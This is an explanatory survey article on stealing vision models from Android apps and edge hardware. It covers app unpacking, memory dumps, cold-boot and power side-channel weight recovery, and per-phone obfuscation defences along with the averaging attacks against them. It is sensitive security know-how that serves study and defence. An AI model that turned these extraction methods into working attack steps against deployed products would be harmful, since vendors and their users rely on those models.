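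A camera that watches for burglars needs the opposite arrangement, in which the server also checks pictures that the camera classifies as empty. Wyze cameras are already online, so this is technically possible, but owners would have to upload far more footage from their homes. For SafetyCore, the same arrangement would mean sending private messages to Google, which the service was built to avoid. Google could put a second model on the phone instead, but an attacker would extract that one too and search for pictures that fool both.

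## Taking vision models out of Android apps

Google's SafetyCore model came in an unencrypted file, and surveys of Android apps show that this is common. Android apps are packaged much like zip archives, so anyone who downloads one can open it and look for a model. Most of the models researchers have found this way process images, for tasks such as tracking faces, reading bank cards or checking identity documents.

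### How many apps give up their models

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. They found 1,468 apps that ran machine learning on the phone. To tell whether a model file was encrypted, they measured its entropy:

H = −(p_0 log₂ p_0 + p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_255 log₂ p_255)

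Here p_i is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. Encrypted bytes look random, so their H is close to the maximum of 8, while ordinary model files scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 apps (41%) left their models unprotected.

The average depends heavily on where the apps came from. One Chinese store supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, and 66% of those protected their models. On Google Play only 26% did, so anyone who unpacked the apps there could extract a model from about three quarters of them.

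Encrypted models can still be extracted, because an app has to decrypt its model before running it. Sun and colleagues ran protected apps on their own phones and looked for the decrypted copy in memory. They tried 82 apps, got the model to run in 29 of them, and extracted it from 18. They report this as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%, and with so few apps the margin of error is about 18 points either way. Many of the other 53 apps are weak evidence about protection, because the researchers often lacked the local phone number or bank account needed to reach the feature that used the model. One loan app encrypted its models and then encrypted the archive that held them, but the researchers still found the models in memory.

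A stolen model can also affect companies that had nothing to do with the leak, because many app makers buy models from the same suppliers. The 18 extracted models were used in 347 apps. One model, found in 81 apps, does liveness detection, checking that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph. An attacker who learns to fool it can use the same attack on all 81 apps, some of which are for banking and loans.

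Sun and colleagues estimate that a thief saves at least $772,040 in development costs. The estimate is rough because $725,000 of it is a year's salary for an assumed team of five engineers. Licence fees are firmer evidence of a motive for theft, because one supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use. The researchers warned 12 vendors and heard back from five, two of which said they had no practical way to protect their models.

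*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that finds the model in an app, isolates the code that runs it, and generates scripts that make the app run the model on demand. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, this worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 83%. The 83% is not directly comparable with the 62%, because someone who can run a model through the app's own code has not necessarily read its weights. They are still a much stronger black-box attacker than a stranger, because they see the exact outputs and can query the model without limit.

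Two other surveys mainly counted models. Nayan and colleagues describe the first, a 2019 survey by Xu and colleagues. Zhou, Gao and colleagues carried out the second for *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), collecting apps to test their own tool.

| Survey | Apps examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | 16,500 from Google Play | Unpacking | 211 models, 19.2% of them encrypted |
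| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | 46,753 from three stores | Unpacking, then reading memory | 41% of 1,468 apps unprotected; models taken from 18 of 29 protected apps |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | 173,905 from Google Play, released in 2021 and 2022 | Unpacking | 244 models in Google's mobile format |
| Ren and colleagues, 2024 | 1,511 that use on-device machine learning | Making the app run its own model | Worked on 1,250 apps |

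The samples differ too much to show a trend, and all four predate SafetyCore. Nayan and colleagues advise some caution in interpreting the numbers, because unpacking works on thousands of apps at once, whereas reading memory takes manual work and some luck in getting the model to run. Even ordinary encryption therefore prevents mass collection. An extracted file may also be useless to a thief who cannot work out what its inputs and outputs represent.

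### Why a copied file gave no gradients

Until recently, having the model file did not make someone a white-box attacker in practice. Most models on phones use TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for small devices. Training software has two rules for each operation, one for computing the output and one for passing gradients backwards. A phone only needs the output, so the mobile format leaves out the gradient rules. It also often stores numbers as 8-bit integers, for which the training software has no gradient rules, and it lets developers add their own operations.

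Researchers who tested phone models therefore used surrogates instead, usually a similar public model. Zhou and colleagues suspected that this understated the danger, and built REOM, a tool that converts the mobile file back into a model that supports gradients.

The tool first translates the file into ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, and then into PyTorch, the software many researchers use for training. Existing converters could do this for only 16 of the 244 models. REOM adds three repairs:

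1. Where the file contains 8-bit weights and a step that scales them back to ordinary numbers, REOM does the scaling once, stores the result and deletes the step.
2. Where an operation exists only in the mobile format, REOM replaces it with simpler ones. Rounding a value to 8 bits, for example, becomes a division, an addition and a limit on the range.
3. Where the converter does not recognise an operation, REOM looks for one with a similar name and accepts it if the two give nearly the same output on 100 random inputs.

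With these repairs, 226 models (92.6%) converted successfully. All 18 failures involved operations that the developers had written themselves or that newer software no longer supported. Private layers also stopped Keen Security Lab from computing gradients on Tesla's network, so they remain an obstacle, though a person can work through them by hand. On nine image classifiers, the converted model's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's.

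Zhou and colleagues then compared two attackers on these nine classifiers. One computed adversarial examples on the converted model. The other used the best available stand-in, a similar public model trained further on suitable pictures. The table shows how often each attacker's examples fooled the original phone model for six of the nine classifiers. The large change to the pictures is a hundred times the size of the small one.

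| Classifier | Surrogate, large change | Converted model, large change | Converted model, small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 10.2% | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| Plants | 41.4% | 99.9% | 72.3% |
| Cassava disease | 30.9% | 99.9% | 58.0% |
| Birds | 27.7% | 99.5% | 56.0% |
| Skin cancer | 3.0% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Sign language | 12.4% | 100% | 0.6% |

Zhou and colleagues' headline comparison, 89% against 10%, comes from the first row of the results table and compares a small change made with the converted model to a large change made with the surrogate. With the large change for both, the gap on that model is even wider. But 89% is the best result for small changes, which barely affected the skin-cancer and sign-language models. Across all nine models, the large change worked on 96% to 100% of pictures with the converted model and on 2% to 41% with the surrogate. When the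 attacker needed one particular wrong answer, the success rate was at least 72% with the converted model and at most 11% with the surrogate.

These results undermine earlier evaluations that assumed a black-box attacker. A surrogate attack mostly measures how closely the surrogate resembles the target. A developer who tested the skin-cancer classifier with one would have seen the attack succeed 3% of the time and might have called the classifier robust, even though an attacker with the app could fool it every time. Surrogate tests also make the plant classifier look far weaker than the skin-cancer one, although both fail almost completely against the large change when the attacker has the app.

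The black-box assumption may still be right for a particular product, but its maker has to show that outsiders cannot get the model. Outsiders can usually get TensorFlow Lite models out of Android apps. In tests on commercial cars by Wang and colleagues, surrogate attacks made without the car's model succeeded 6.67% of the time, but that rate is not an upper limit for an attacker who has the weights. Zhou and colleagues altered picture files directly, however, so their percentages would be lower for an attacker who has to work through a camera.

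### Compiled models and what a decompiler recovers

Some developers use a deep-learning compiler to turn the network into machine code instead of shipping a model file. Each operation becomes a function, and the weights are unlabelled blocks of numbers. Zhou and colleagues say their tool cannot handle this case.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reverses the compilation of a model into machine code. It assumes the attacker has the complete program, can run it and can watch its memory, which is true of anyone with the app and a suitable phone. A general-purpose decompiler first turns the machine code into more readable code. A language model, GPT-4o, then identifies what each function computes, often from small clues. For example, the constant 0.020408, which is about 1/49, shows that a function averages blocks of 7 by 7 values. Running the program once on any valid input shows where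 the weights are and how the functions pass results to each other.

NeuroDeX rebuilt nearly identical models from 88 programs with ordinary weights, after the researchers corrected a few errors. It recognised 99.2% of operations in programs from one compiler and 97.6% in programs from the other. The best earlier tool, BTD, had looked strong because 57.9% of its training examples for one compiler also appeared in its test set. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap and retrained BTD, its average accuracy fell to between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler version.

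NeuroDeX did worse on 8-bit models, which are common on phones. On eight such programs, the rebuilt model matched the original's top answer 72% of the time on average. The scaling factors were hard to separate from other multiplications in the code, so the tool estimated some of them by training on the program's outputs. Eight programs are a small sample, but a copy that agrees 72% of the time should be a better surrogate than an unrelated public model. Li and colleagues did not compute adversarial examples on the copies, so the size of that advantage is unknown. NeuroDeX used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a newer language model would probably make fewer mistakes.

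Compilation therefore slows theft but can't prevent it, because the phone has to run the whole computation where its owner can observe it. Developers can instead move part of the computation into hardware that the owner can't read, or accept that someone will extract the model and try to make the stolen copy less useful.

### A different model for every phone

One group of researchers published two defences that take the second approach. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) describes VeilNN, and *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) describes BMO, short for boundary-aware model obfuscation. Both assume that the attacker unpacks the app on one phone, gets full access to its model and computes adversarial examples to use against other people's phones. In both defences, the vendor alters the model slightly before each delivery, so that no two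 users have the same one. DeepMTD has the same aim but retrains its variants on the device, whereas with VeilNN and BMO the vendor makes them without retraining.

VeilNN changes both the weights and the layout of the network:

1. It adds groups of extra neurons whose effects cancel. Two new neurons might compute the same number, for example, which the next layer multiplies by 0.3 in one case and −0.3 in the other.
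2. It perturbs the weights. Singular value decomposition writes a table of weights as W = U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly the layer responds in each direction. VeilNN adds a small random amount to each of these strengths.
3. It rearranges the layers. It inserts pairs of layers that together do nothing, splits one layer into two that run side by side, and merges unrelated layers into one.

The first and third steps do not change the network's outputs, so on their own they cannot stop an adversarial example. Whether a picture fools a network depends only on what the network outputs for it. All the protection against adversarial examples has to come from the second step, which does change the outputs. The first and third steps are there to stop an attacker from recovering the original model.

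Zhang and colleagues support the second step with a formula. They argue that the success rate of an attack carried from one copy to another is at most a constant times

cos θ = (s_1 t_1 + s_2 t_2 + …) / √[(s_1² + s_2² + …)(t_1² + t_2² + …)],

where the s_i are the strengths in the attacker's copy and the t_i those in the victim's. They also assume that the random changes are small, and under that assumption the formula promises very little. If no strength moves by more than 10%, cos θ cannot fall below 0.98, so the limit on the attacker drops by 2% at most. The measured protection is much greater than that, which suggests that it comes from changes too large for the argument to cover.

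BMO leaves the layout alone. It treats each row of a weight table as an arrow, with a length m and a direction d, and changes only the direction:

d′ = (d + noise) / |d + noise|, and the new row is m × d′.

For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If the noise turns the direction into (0.6, 0.9), BMO shrinks that back to length 1 and multiplies by 5, giving roughly (2.77, 4.16). BMO adds noise only to the largest entries. Altering the top 10% cut the success of a one-step attack from 100% to 51%, and altering more than half added little further protection. Keeping the lengths fixed is meant to preserve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got much less protection when they put the noise into the lengths instead.

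Both defences work because an ordinary picture usually lies far from the boundary between two classes, while an adversarial example made with a minimal change lies just across it. If the victim's copy has a slightly different boundary, the adversarial example may fall back on the correct side. Ordinary pictures rarely change sides, so accuracy drops only a little.

### What still gets through

The published averages are not directly comparable because the two papers define a successful attack differently. For VeilNN, any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. For BMO, the phone must give the particular wrong answer that the attacker chose, and any other mistake counts as a successful defense.

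| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of attacks stopped | 49.19% | 68.68% |
| Best reported competing defence | Retraining, 30% to 44% | 22.32% |
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | One chosen wrong answer |
| Average loss of accuracy | About 3 points | About 1 point |
| Share stopped if the attacker has the original model | About 20% | At most 46% |

VeilNN's best result was 81.19%, but on average just over half the attacks succeeded. That is too unreliable for an attacker who needs one sticker or picture to work on every phone, but enough for one who is content to fool half of them. In the SafetyCore case, a person sending unwanted pictures could send several with different alterations. If each has a 51% chance of getting past the recipient's filter, independently of the others, at least one of three succeeds about 88% of the time. The victim's phone also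 gives no warning, because it runs a single model and has nothing to compare the answer with.

Larger changes to a picture defeat the defences more easily because they push it well past both boundaries. VeilNN stopped 57% of attacks at the weakest setting and 35% at the strongest. BMO stopped more than 65% of faint attacks and about 55% of attacks twice the size of the largest faint ones. Zhang and colleagues treat the stronger attacks as outside the threat model because people can see them. That is reasonable when a picture has to look untouched, but not for stickers or patches, which they did not test.

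BMO's headline average also seems to lean on easy tasks. The protected models in that comparison kept 97.54% accuracy, which is typical of handwritten digits and out of reach for phone-sized networks on ImageNet. A supplementary test used a stronger attack on several kinds of network and gave these ranges:

| Pictures | Share of attacks stopped by BMO |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 62% to 90% |
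| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 35% to 61% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 46% to 59% |
| Larger photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 39% to 62% |

BMO does about as well on photographs as VeilNN's average. Zhang and colleagues also found that it still works with 16-bit numbers, though protection fell by 3 to 6 points at moderate noise levels. They did not report a test at 8 bits, the precision that caused most of REOM's problems. Coarser rounding could erase some of the differences between copies or add new ones.

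Both papers report that adversarial training stopped 0% of attacks. This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the best adversarially trained network still classifies 75% of pictures correctly when the attacker has all its weights. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted only examples that had already fooled the attacker's own copy of the model. A defence that gives every phone the same model then scores 0% by definition, however few such examples exist. The comparison does show that adversarial training alone leaves every phone exposed to the same examples, but not that it is useless. Neither paper reports a test that combines adversarial training with giving phones different models.

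### Attackers who compare several phones

The random noise differs from copy to copy, so an attacker with several copies can reduce it by averaging them. If the vendor adds independent noise to a weight w, copy k contains w + n_k, and the average of N copies contains w plus noise smaller by a factor of √N. With 25 copies, a fifth of the noise remains. BMO is especially vulnerable because its copies all have the same layout, so the attacker can compare them weight by weight.

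For BMO, Zhang and colleagues assume that a strong attacker who has collected many copies ends up knowing the original model, and they test that case. Attacks computed on the original succeeded at least 54% of the time, even at the highest noise setting. For VeilNN, the same kind of attacker succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 46% for an attacker with only one phone's copy.

VeilNN's rearranged layers are supposed to make the copies hard to line up, but Zhang and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker who pools several copies. Such an attacker may not need to line them up. They could search for one change that fools all the copies at once, a method that raised transfer to an unseen DeepMTD variant from 7% to 51%. VeilNN's copies are weaker to begin with, since 46% of examples already transfer from a single copy.

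An attacker may also get the original without any averaging. If the vendor shipped the unaltered model in an earlier version of the app, everyone who kept the old package already has it. The new defence would then start from the 80% figure unless the vendor retrained the model first. Someone who steals the original from the vendor's own computers has the same advantage.

### Undoing scrambled weights

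Work on large language models gives another reason to doubt defences that rearrange a model's weights without changing its outputs. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who smuggles a model out of a data centre in small pieces over many days. The defender periodically changes the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces taken on different days don't fit together.

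The trick uses two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K, that a language model always combines as the product W_Qᵀ W_K. The defender picks any invertible matrix O and replaces the tables with

W_Q′ = (O⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q and W_K′ = O W_K.

Both tables now look completely different, but O⁻¹ and O cancel when the model multiplies the tables, so the product is the same as before. Its singular value decomposition is therefore also the same every day, which gives the attacker a fixed frame of reference for both tables. Some ambiguity remains, and the attacker resolves it with a little training.

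Brown and colleagues moved one scrambled layer from a model with 1.5 billion weights into a smaller model and adjusted only the connections. They recovered a working layer within tens of training steps. Recovering the entire model this way was much harder, so the result shows a weakness in the scrambling method but not a complete theft.

VeilNN differs because its noise changes the outputs, and no such procedure can remove that noise exactly from a single copy. Its cancelling neurons and extra layers are closer to the language-model case. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker would need about 2ⁿ steps to find the added neurons among n. That figure assumes the attacker tries every combination, which a sensible attacker would avoid, because neurons whose effects cancel are linearly dependent and standard matrix calculations find such dependence quickly. They concede that compression tools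 could detect the neurons and rely on the noise to hide them, but small noise should only blur the pattern.

A thief who wants the model for its commercial value may not bother to undo the alterations, because the altered copy on the phone still works, though it is about 3 points less accurate than the original. Zhang and colleagues write that VeilNN "completely prevents direct extraction attacks", but this refers to particular conversion and analysis tools, and they assume in their threat model that the attacker already has the copy.

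### Delivering the copies

Making a copy takes little computation, since BMO needs only one pass over the weights. Delivering it is harder because app stores normally send the same package to everyone. The vendor could leave the model out of the package and have the app download it after installation. Google's and Apple's developer tools already allowed this when Sun and colleagues did their survey, which found 109 apps that included machine-learning software but no model.

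The vendor would then have to run a server that sends each user a different file and records who received which one. If reinstalling the app produced a different copy every time, an attacker could collect 25 copies on one phone in an afternoon. If each copy were tied to an account or device, the attacker would need a separate account or device for each one.

Randomly altering each copy also makes testing harder. The loss of 1 to 3 points is an average, and among millions of copies some will be noticeably worse. A vendor of an identity check or a medical app would want to test each copy before sending it, and could not reproduce a customer's problem without that customer's exact model.

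Using fewer variants would avoid most of this work while reducing protection only slightly. If the vendor made 100 versions, tested them all and assigned them at random, an attacker who extracted one would fool the 1% of phones that share it and, using VeilNN's figure, about 45.5% of the others. The overall success rate would be about 46%, almost the same as with a unique copy for every user. Unique copies would be worth the extra work only if far fewer adversarial examples made for one copy also worked on others.

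Unique copies also make it possible to trace a leaked model to the phone it came from. Brown and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this on a language model by hiding a 128-bit label in the weights of one layer. The label took a tenth of a second to compute and remained fully readable after further training. They did not try to remove it, and a thief who averaged the copies from several phones would probably blur both the label and the noise.

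## Reading weights from edge chips

VeilNN and BMO assume that the owner of a phone can read its model. Some vendors try to prevent this by encrypting the model file, and some also add hardware that hides the weights while the chip computes with them. Someone with the device can still look for the weights wherever they appear unencrypted.

### Models in working memory

Sun and colleagues extracted decrypted models from the memory of their own phones, mostly by hand. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes AiP, a tool that automates such a search for forensic investigators. Its example is a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The car's model may have kept learning after the car left the factory, so the manufacturer's original could differ from the one that made the mistake. Investigators may also lack the key to decrypt the stored copy.

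AiP works from two snapshots, one of main memory and one of the graphics processor's memory. Graphics memory holds the weights as long runs of numbers, with nothing to show where one layer ends and the next begins. However, the machine-learning software keeps a record in main memory of each layer's name and shape and the address of its weights. AiP finds the model's top-level record and follows it down to the layers, discarding leftovers such as layers that the software has released but not yet overwritten. It then creates an empty network with the same structure and fills in the weights.

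Oygenblik and colleagues tested five kinds of network, four of them image classifiers, under six versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch. AiP recovered all 30 models completely, including one with 94.6 million weights, and every rebuilt model had the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took 1 to 11 minutes with PyTorch and 17 minutes to 6 hours with TensorFlow.

The rebuilt models also made hidden triggers easier to detect. The researchers planted triggers in 24 sign classifiers. A detector that used the weights found all 24 in about an hour and a half, with four false alarms. A detector that could only query the models took around two days and found none.

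These tests ran on ordinary Linux computers whose whole memory the researchers could copy. A locked car computer does not allow that, and a computer with its own data formats would need new recovery software. But a thief who has taken over a device's operating system has the same access the researchers had.

### Memory that keeps its contents when cold

A thief who cannot log in may still be able to read the memory. Memory chips lose their contents gradually when the power goes off, and more slowly when they are cold. In a cold-boot attack, the thief cools the memory, restarts the device with other software and copies what is left.

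In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) tried to read model weights from a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) connected to an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 (a plug-in accelerator for neural networks). They assumed that the vendor had encrypted the storage card and the model file and had set a password. These protections did not help, because the Raspberry Pi decrypts the model before passing it to the accelerator.

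The attack recovered the architecture in all 100 attempts on each of six small image classifiers. About 0.04% of the recovered weights were wrong, and the copies lost at most 0.5% of the originals' accuracy. On one of the networks, 97.66% of adversarial examples that fooled the original also fooled the copy. An attacker needs examples built on the copy to fool the original, but the two models are so similar that the direction should hardly matter.

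The result depends heavily on temperature. At −30 °C, 99.96% of the memory survived, compared with 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. An error rate of 1% reduced some models' accuracy by up to 70%. Won and colleagues repaired the faulty copies by training them to imitate the original's answers on unlabelled photographs, which usually brought the loss below 10%. After the repair, 82% to 89% of adversarial examples still transferred from the copy to the original.

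Won and colleagues estimate that the equipment for the attack costs under $10, compared with $1,000 to $10,000 for measuring power draw and $10,000 to $100,000 for measuring electromagnetic emissions. Clearing the device's memory at start-up defeats the simple version of the attack. Intel instead recommended protected hardware areas, which cheap boards may not have.

*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) notes that an attacker can also record the model as it travels over the wires between memory and chip. Encrypting the memory prevents this, although the pattern of reads and writes still reveals the architecture. Tesla's Hardware 4 already blocks these simpler attacks, but researchers broke into it by inducing voltage faults.

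### How one multiplication reveals a weight

Even with encrypted memory, the arithmetic unit has to work with the real numbers. A neural network consists mostly of multiply-and-add steps, in which the chip multiplies an input x by a weight w and adds the result to a running sum s:

s_new = s_old + w × x

Flipping a stored bit takes a little current, so power draw and electromagnetic emission depend slightly on how many bits of the sum change. Suppose the sum starts at 0 and the weight is either 3 or 5. For an input of x = 3, a weight of 3 gives 9 (1001 in binary), which flips two bits, and a weight of 5 gives 15 (1111), which flips four. For x = 5, a weight of 3 gives 15, which flips four bits, and a weight of 5 gives 25 (11001), which flips three. If the signal is stronger for x = 5 than for x = 3, the weight is probably 3.

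Real measurements are much too noisy to identify a weight from two inputs. The attacker instead records the same step for many known inputs and predicts the bit flips for each possible weight. The weight whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is probably the right one. With N measurements, noise alone produces correlations of around 1/√N, so a signal ten times fainter needs about a hundred times as many measurements.

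Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the new sum and move on to the second. Testing the weights one at a time keeps the search manageable, because nine 16-bit weights have far too many combinations to try together. If values are limited to between −5 and 5, each weight has only about 35,000 candidates.

### BarraCUDA on Nvidia's Jetson boards

Researchers had extracted weights from simple chips through physical signals for years, but graphics processors are harder to attack because they run many calculations at once, at high speed and with unpredictable timing. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to extract weights from one this way, in *BarraCUDA* (2023), which was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They assume that the attacker can open the device, knows the network's architecture and has an identical board on which to learn where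 each weight leaks. They also assume that the device's software has no flaws the attacker could use.

They targeted two Jetson boards, which Nvidia sells for cameras, robots and similar products. Both ran a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier designed for small devices.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers attacked successfully | First two | First |
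| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Measurements needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time to collect and align them | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

EfficientNet-B0 has about 5 million weights, so the larger set of recovered weights is roughly 0.2% of the model. At six minutes per weight, extracting all of them would take one graphics card about 57 years, or a thousand cards about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues say that a full extraction was beyond their own resources but not those of a well-funded company or a state. They expect that the same measurements would work for deeper layers, so extracting those would mainly require more computation.

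The 8-bit format makes the weights harder to recover. In most layers, the Orin's processor adds four products in a single step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. In a test on a single separate layer, Horvath and colleagues avoided this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. Inside a real network, an attacker controls only the picture and would have to find pictures that produce zeros in the right places several layers down, which nobody has yet shown to work in practice.

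Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a company that sells cameras to the public cannot do. Vendors could shuffle the order of the multiplications or mix random numbers into them, but this would slow recognition.

### Small errors in the first layer

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, surveyed 27 physical attacks. In most of those that recover weights, the researchers demonstrated the method on a single 3 by 3 filter, which has nine weights, and assumed it would work on the rest of the network. Horváth and colleagues dispute that assumption because an attacker has to calculate the first layer's output to attack the second layer, so mistakes in the first layer corrupt the guesses for the second.

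The researchers simulated imperfect weight recovery by adding random errors to complete networks trained on CIFAR-10. MobileNet, a network for small devices, needed a correlation of more than 0.9994 between the recovered and original weights to stay above 77.8% accuracy. The best extraction at the time reached 0.9975. DenseNet-121 has more than four times as many layers but tolerated errors better, so depth alone does not determine how sensitive a stolen copy is to errors.

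These simulations probably make theft look harder than it is. A thief with some suitable pictures could repair a damaged copy by training it further, as Won and colleagues did. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues note that weights with errors may be good enough for computing adversarial examples. Even the architecture alone, which takes far fewer measurements to recover, helps an attacker build a better surrogate.

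The emissions also carry information about what the camera sees. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues identified with 88.6% accuracy which handwritten digit a network on a programmable chip was processing, without knowing the network's weights or architecture. This attack would require a probe next to the camera, so the risk is mainly in places where strangers can get close to the hardware.

### Microcontrollers

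Many cheap sensors run small networks on microcontrollers, simple chips that do one calculation after another. Weights are much easier to extract from these chips. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) describes recovering weights and activation functions (the simple operations between layers) from electromagnetic measurements of chips including an ARM Cortex-M3. *Leaky Nets* (2021) extends such attacks to three other types of microcontroller, where individual multiplications and additions appear as separate peaks in the power signal.

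Clock speed and parallelism explain much of the difference. Horvath and colleagues list earlier attacks on microcontrollers running at 20 to 100 MHz, while the graphics processors they studied ran at 625 and 920 MHz. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that could recover filters only if they had one input and one output channel. Almost every filter in a practical vision network has more channels than that.

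Shuffling the order in which a chip uses its weights suits microcontrollers because the attack depends on knowing which weight is in use at each moment. *BlackJack* (2023) proposes a hardware unit that does this shuffling. Repeating the standard attack on the protected device produced a much less accurate network.

### Why a whole vision model rarely fits in a protected area

A trusted execution environment stops the cheaper attacks, but its protected area is usually small. In *DarkneTZ* (2020), the program inside TrustZone, the protected area on many Arm chips, had about 11 MB of memory. EfficientNet-B0's 5 million weights take up around 10 MB in 16-bit form, which would leave little room for intermediate results. A version of ResNet-152 with 60 million weights, one of the networks that AiP recovered, needs about 240 MB in 32-bit form.

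*Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (2021) explains that Intel's protected areas can encrypt parts of a large model and swap them in and out of ordinary memory, but each swap takes time. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) reports that better memory management made recognition inside TrustZone 3.13 times as fast and cut power use by two thirds.

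The larger problem is that the accelerator normally sits outside the protected area. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *TEESlice* that fully shielding a model can slow it by up to 50 times. At that speed, a vision system that normally needs 33 milliseconds per frame would take 1.65 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres. Very small models are an exception. DeepMTD took about half a millisecond per clean sign, so even if it ran 50 times slower, it would finish within one frame.

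### What an attacker learns from the unshielded part

Most researchers have therefore tried to shield only the important part of the model and run the rest on the accelerator. Li, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on such designs. Some shield the last layers, others the first layers or the largest weights.

An attacker can recover the weights of a shielded layer without reading the shield's contents. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, and the attacker can see both x and the result y = Wx. Each observation gives a set of equations for the weights, so if the layer has 512 inputs, 512 independent observations are enough to solve for W exactly. The design must therefore disguise the data that enters and leaves the shield as well as the weights.

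Li, Zhang and colleagues then tested five representative designs against an attacker who also downloads public models. Vendors commonly start from a public model and train it further on their own data, so the attacker can use the same public model to fill in the shielded layers. The stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was shielded. With no shield the figure was 4.57, so some of these designs gave almost no protection. The researchers attribute this to choosing which layers to shield only after training has spread what the model learns from the private data across all its weights.

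TEESlice reverses the order by separating the public and private parts of the model before training. The vendor takes a public network, leaves its weights unchanged and trains small additional pieces on the private data. The vendor then removes as many of these pieces as possible without losing accuracy. The public network runs on the accelerator because its weights are not secret, and the private pieces run in the protected area.

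The data passing between them still needs protection. The protected area adds random numbers r to the data x before sending it out, and the accelerator computes

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr.

The protected area subtracts the precomputed Wr to get Wx. The accelerator never receives x itself, but computing Wr takes as much work as running the layer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice protected models as well as shielding the whole model did, with about a tenth of the computation and no measurable loss of accuracy. Their threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks on the protected area, because they judge the cost too high for the gain. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a thief equipped like Horvath and colleagues. The threat model also focuses on theft. An attacker who wants to fool the model learns exactly which public network it builds on, and that network should make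 a better surrogate than a guessed one.

### Scrambled weights on the accelerator

Other designs scramble the weights, put them all on the accelerator, and keep the key in the protected area. ShadowNet, for example, shuffles the filters and multiplies each by a secret number. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists several such schemes and an attack, ArrowMatch, which compares scrambled weights with those of the public model.

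The comparison works because further training changes the weights only slightly. For example, the vendor's training might turn a public column of weights (1, 2, 2) into (1.1, 1.9, 2). The scheme then multiplies the column by 5 and moves it elsewhere in the table as (5.5, 9.5, 10). The public and moved columns still point in almost the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.999), so the attacker can match them and undo the move.

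ArrowCloak adds a random mask to hide the directions, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how to remove it. All the columns share the mask's few underlying patterns, which singular value decomposition can identify. The attack then matches the columns to those of a public model and fits the remaining numbers, without queries or training data. The paper covers language models, but *MirageNet* (2026) reports that similar comparisons with public weights, combined with queries, produce near-identical copies of models under other scrambling schemes. These attacks are possible because the protected model was built from a public one, and vision developers start from public models as often as other developers do.

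*Amulet* (2025) proves mathematically that its scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals, and it needs only two exchanges with the protected area for each picture. The proof is a much better basis for security than assuming that nobody will find a pattern, though it does not cover a probe held over the chip. New hardware could have less overhead. In *GuardNN* (2020), Hua, Umar and colleagues built a prototype accelerator that does its own encryption and slows recognition by about 3%. For existing Arm chips, Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe ASGARD, which uses virtualisation to extend the protected area to the accelerator.

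| Approach | Reported cost | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the protected area | Up to 50 times slower | The model must fit or be swapped in pieces |
| TEESlice | About a tenth of the computing cost of alternatives | The vendor must build and train the model this way |
| Amulet | Up to 4.8 times the delay of an unprotected graphics processor | Two exchanges with the protected area per picture |
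| GuardNN | About 3% slower | A new chip |

### Which vendors gain from making extraction expensive

A thief can extract a model or build a substitute. If a substitute would cost $50,000 to build, the vendor gains nothing by raising the cost of extraction above that, because the thief will build the substitute instead. Protection is worth most when a substitute would be expensive or perform poorly.

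How closely a stolen model must match the original depends on the thief's purpose. Joud and colleagues distinguish copies that perform the task as accurately as the original from copies that give the same answers, including the same mistakes. A competitor needs the first kind, while someone computing adversarial examples wants the second.

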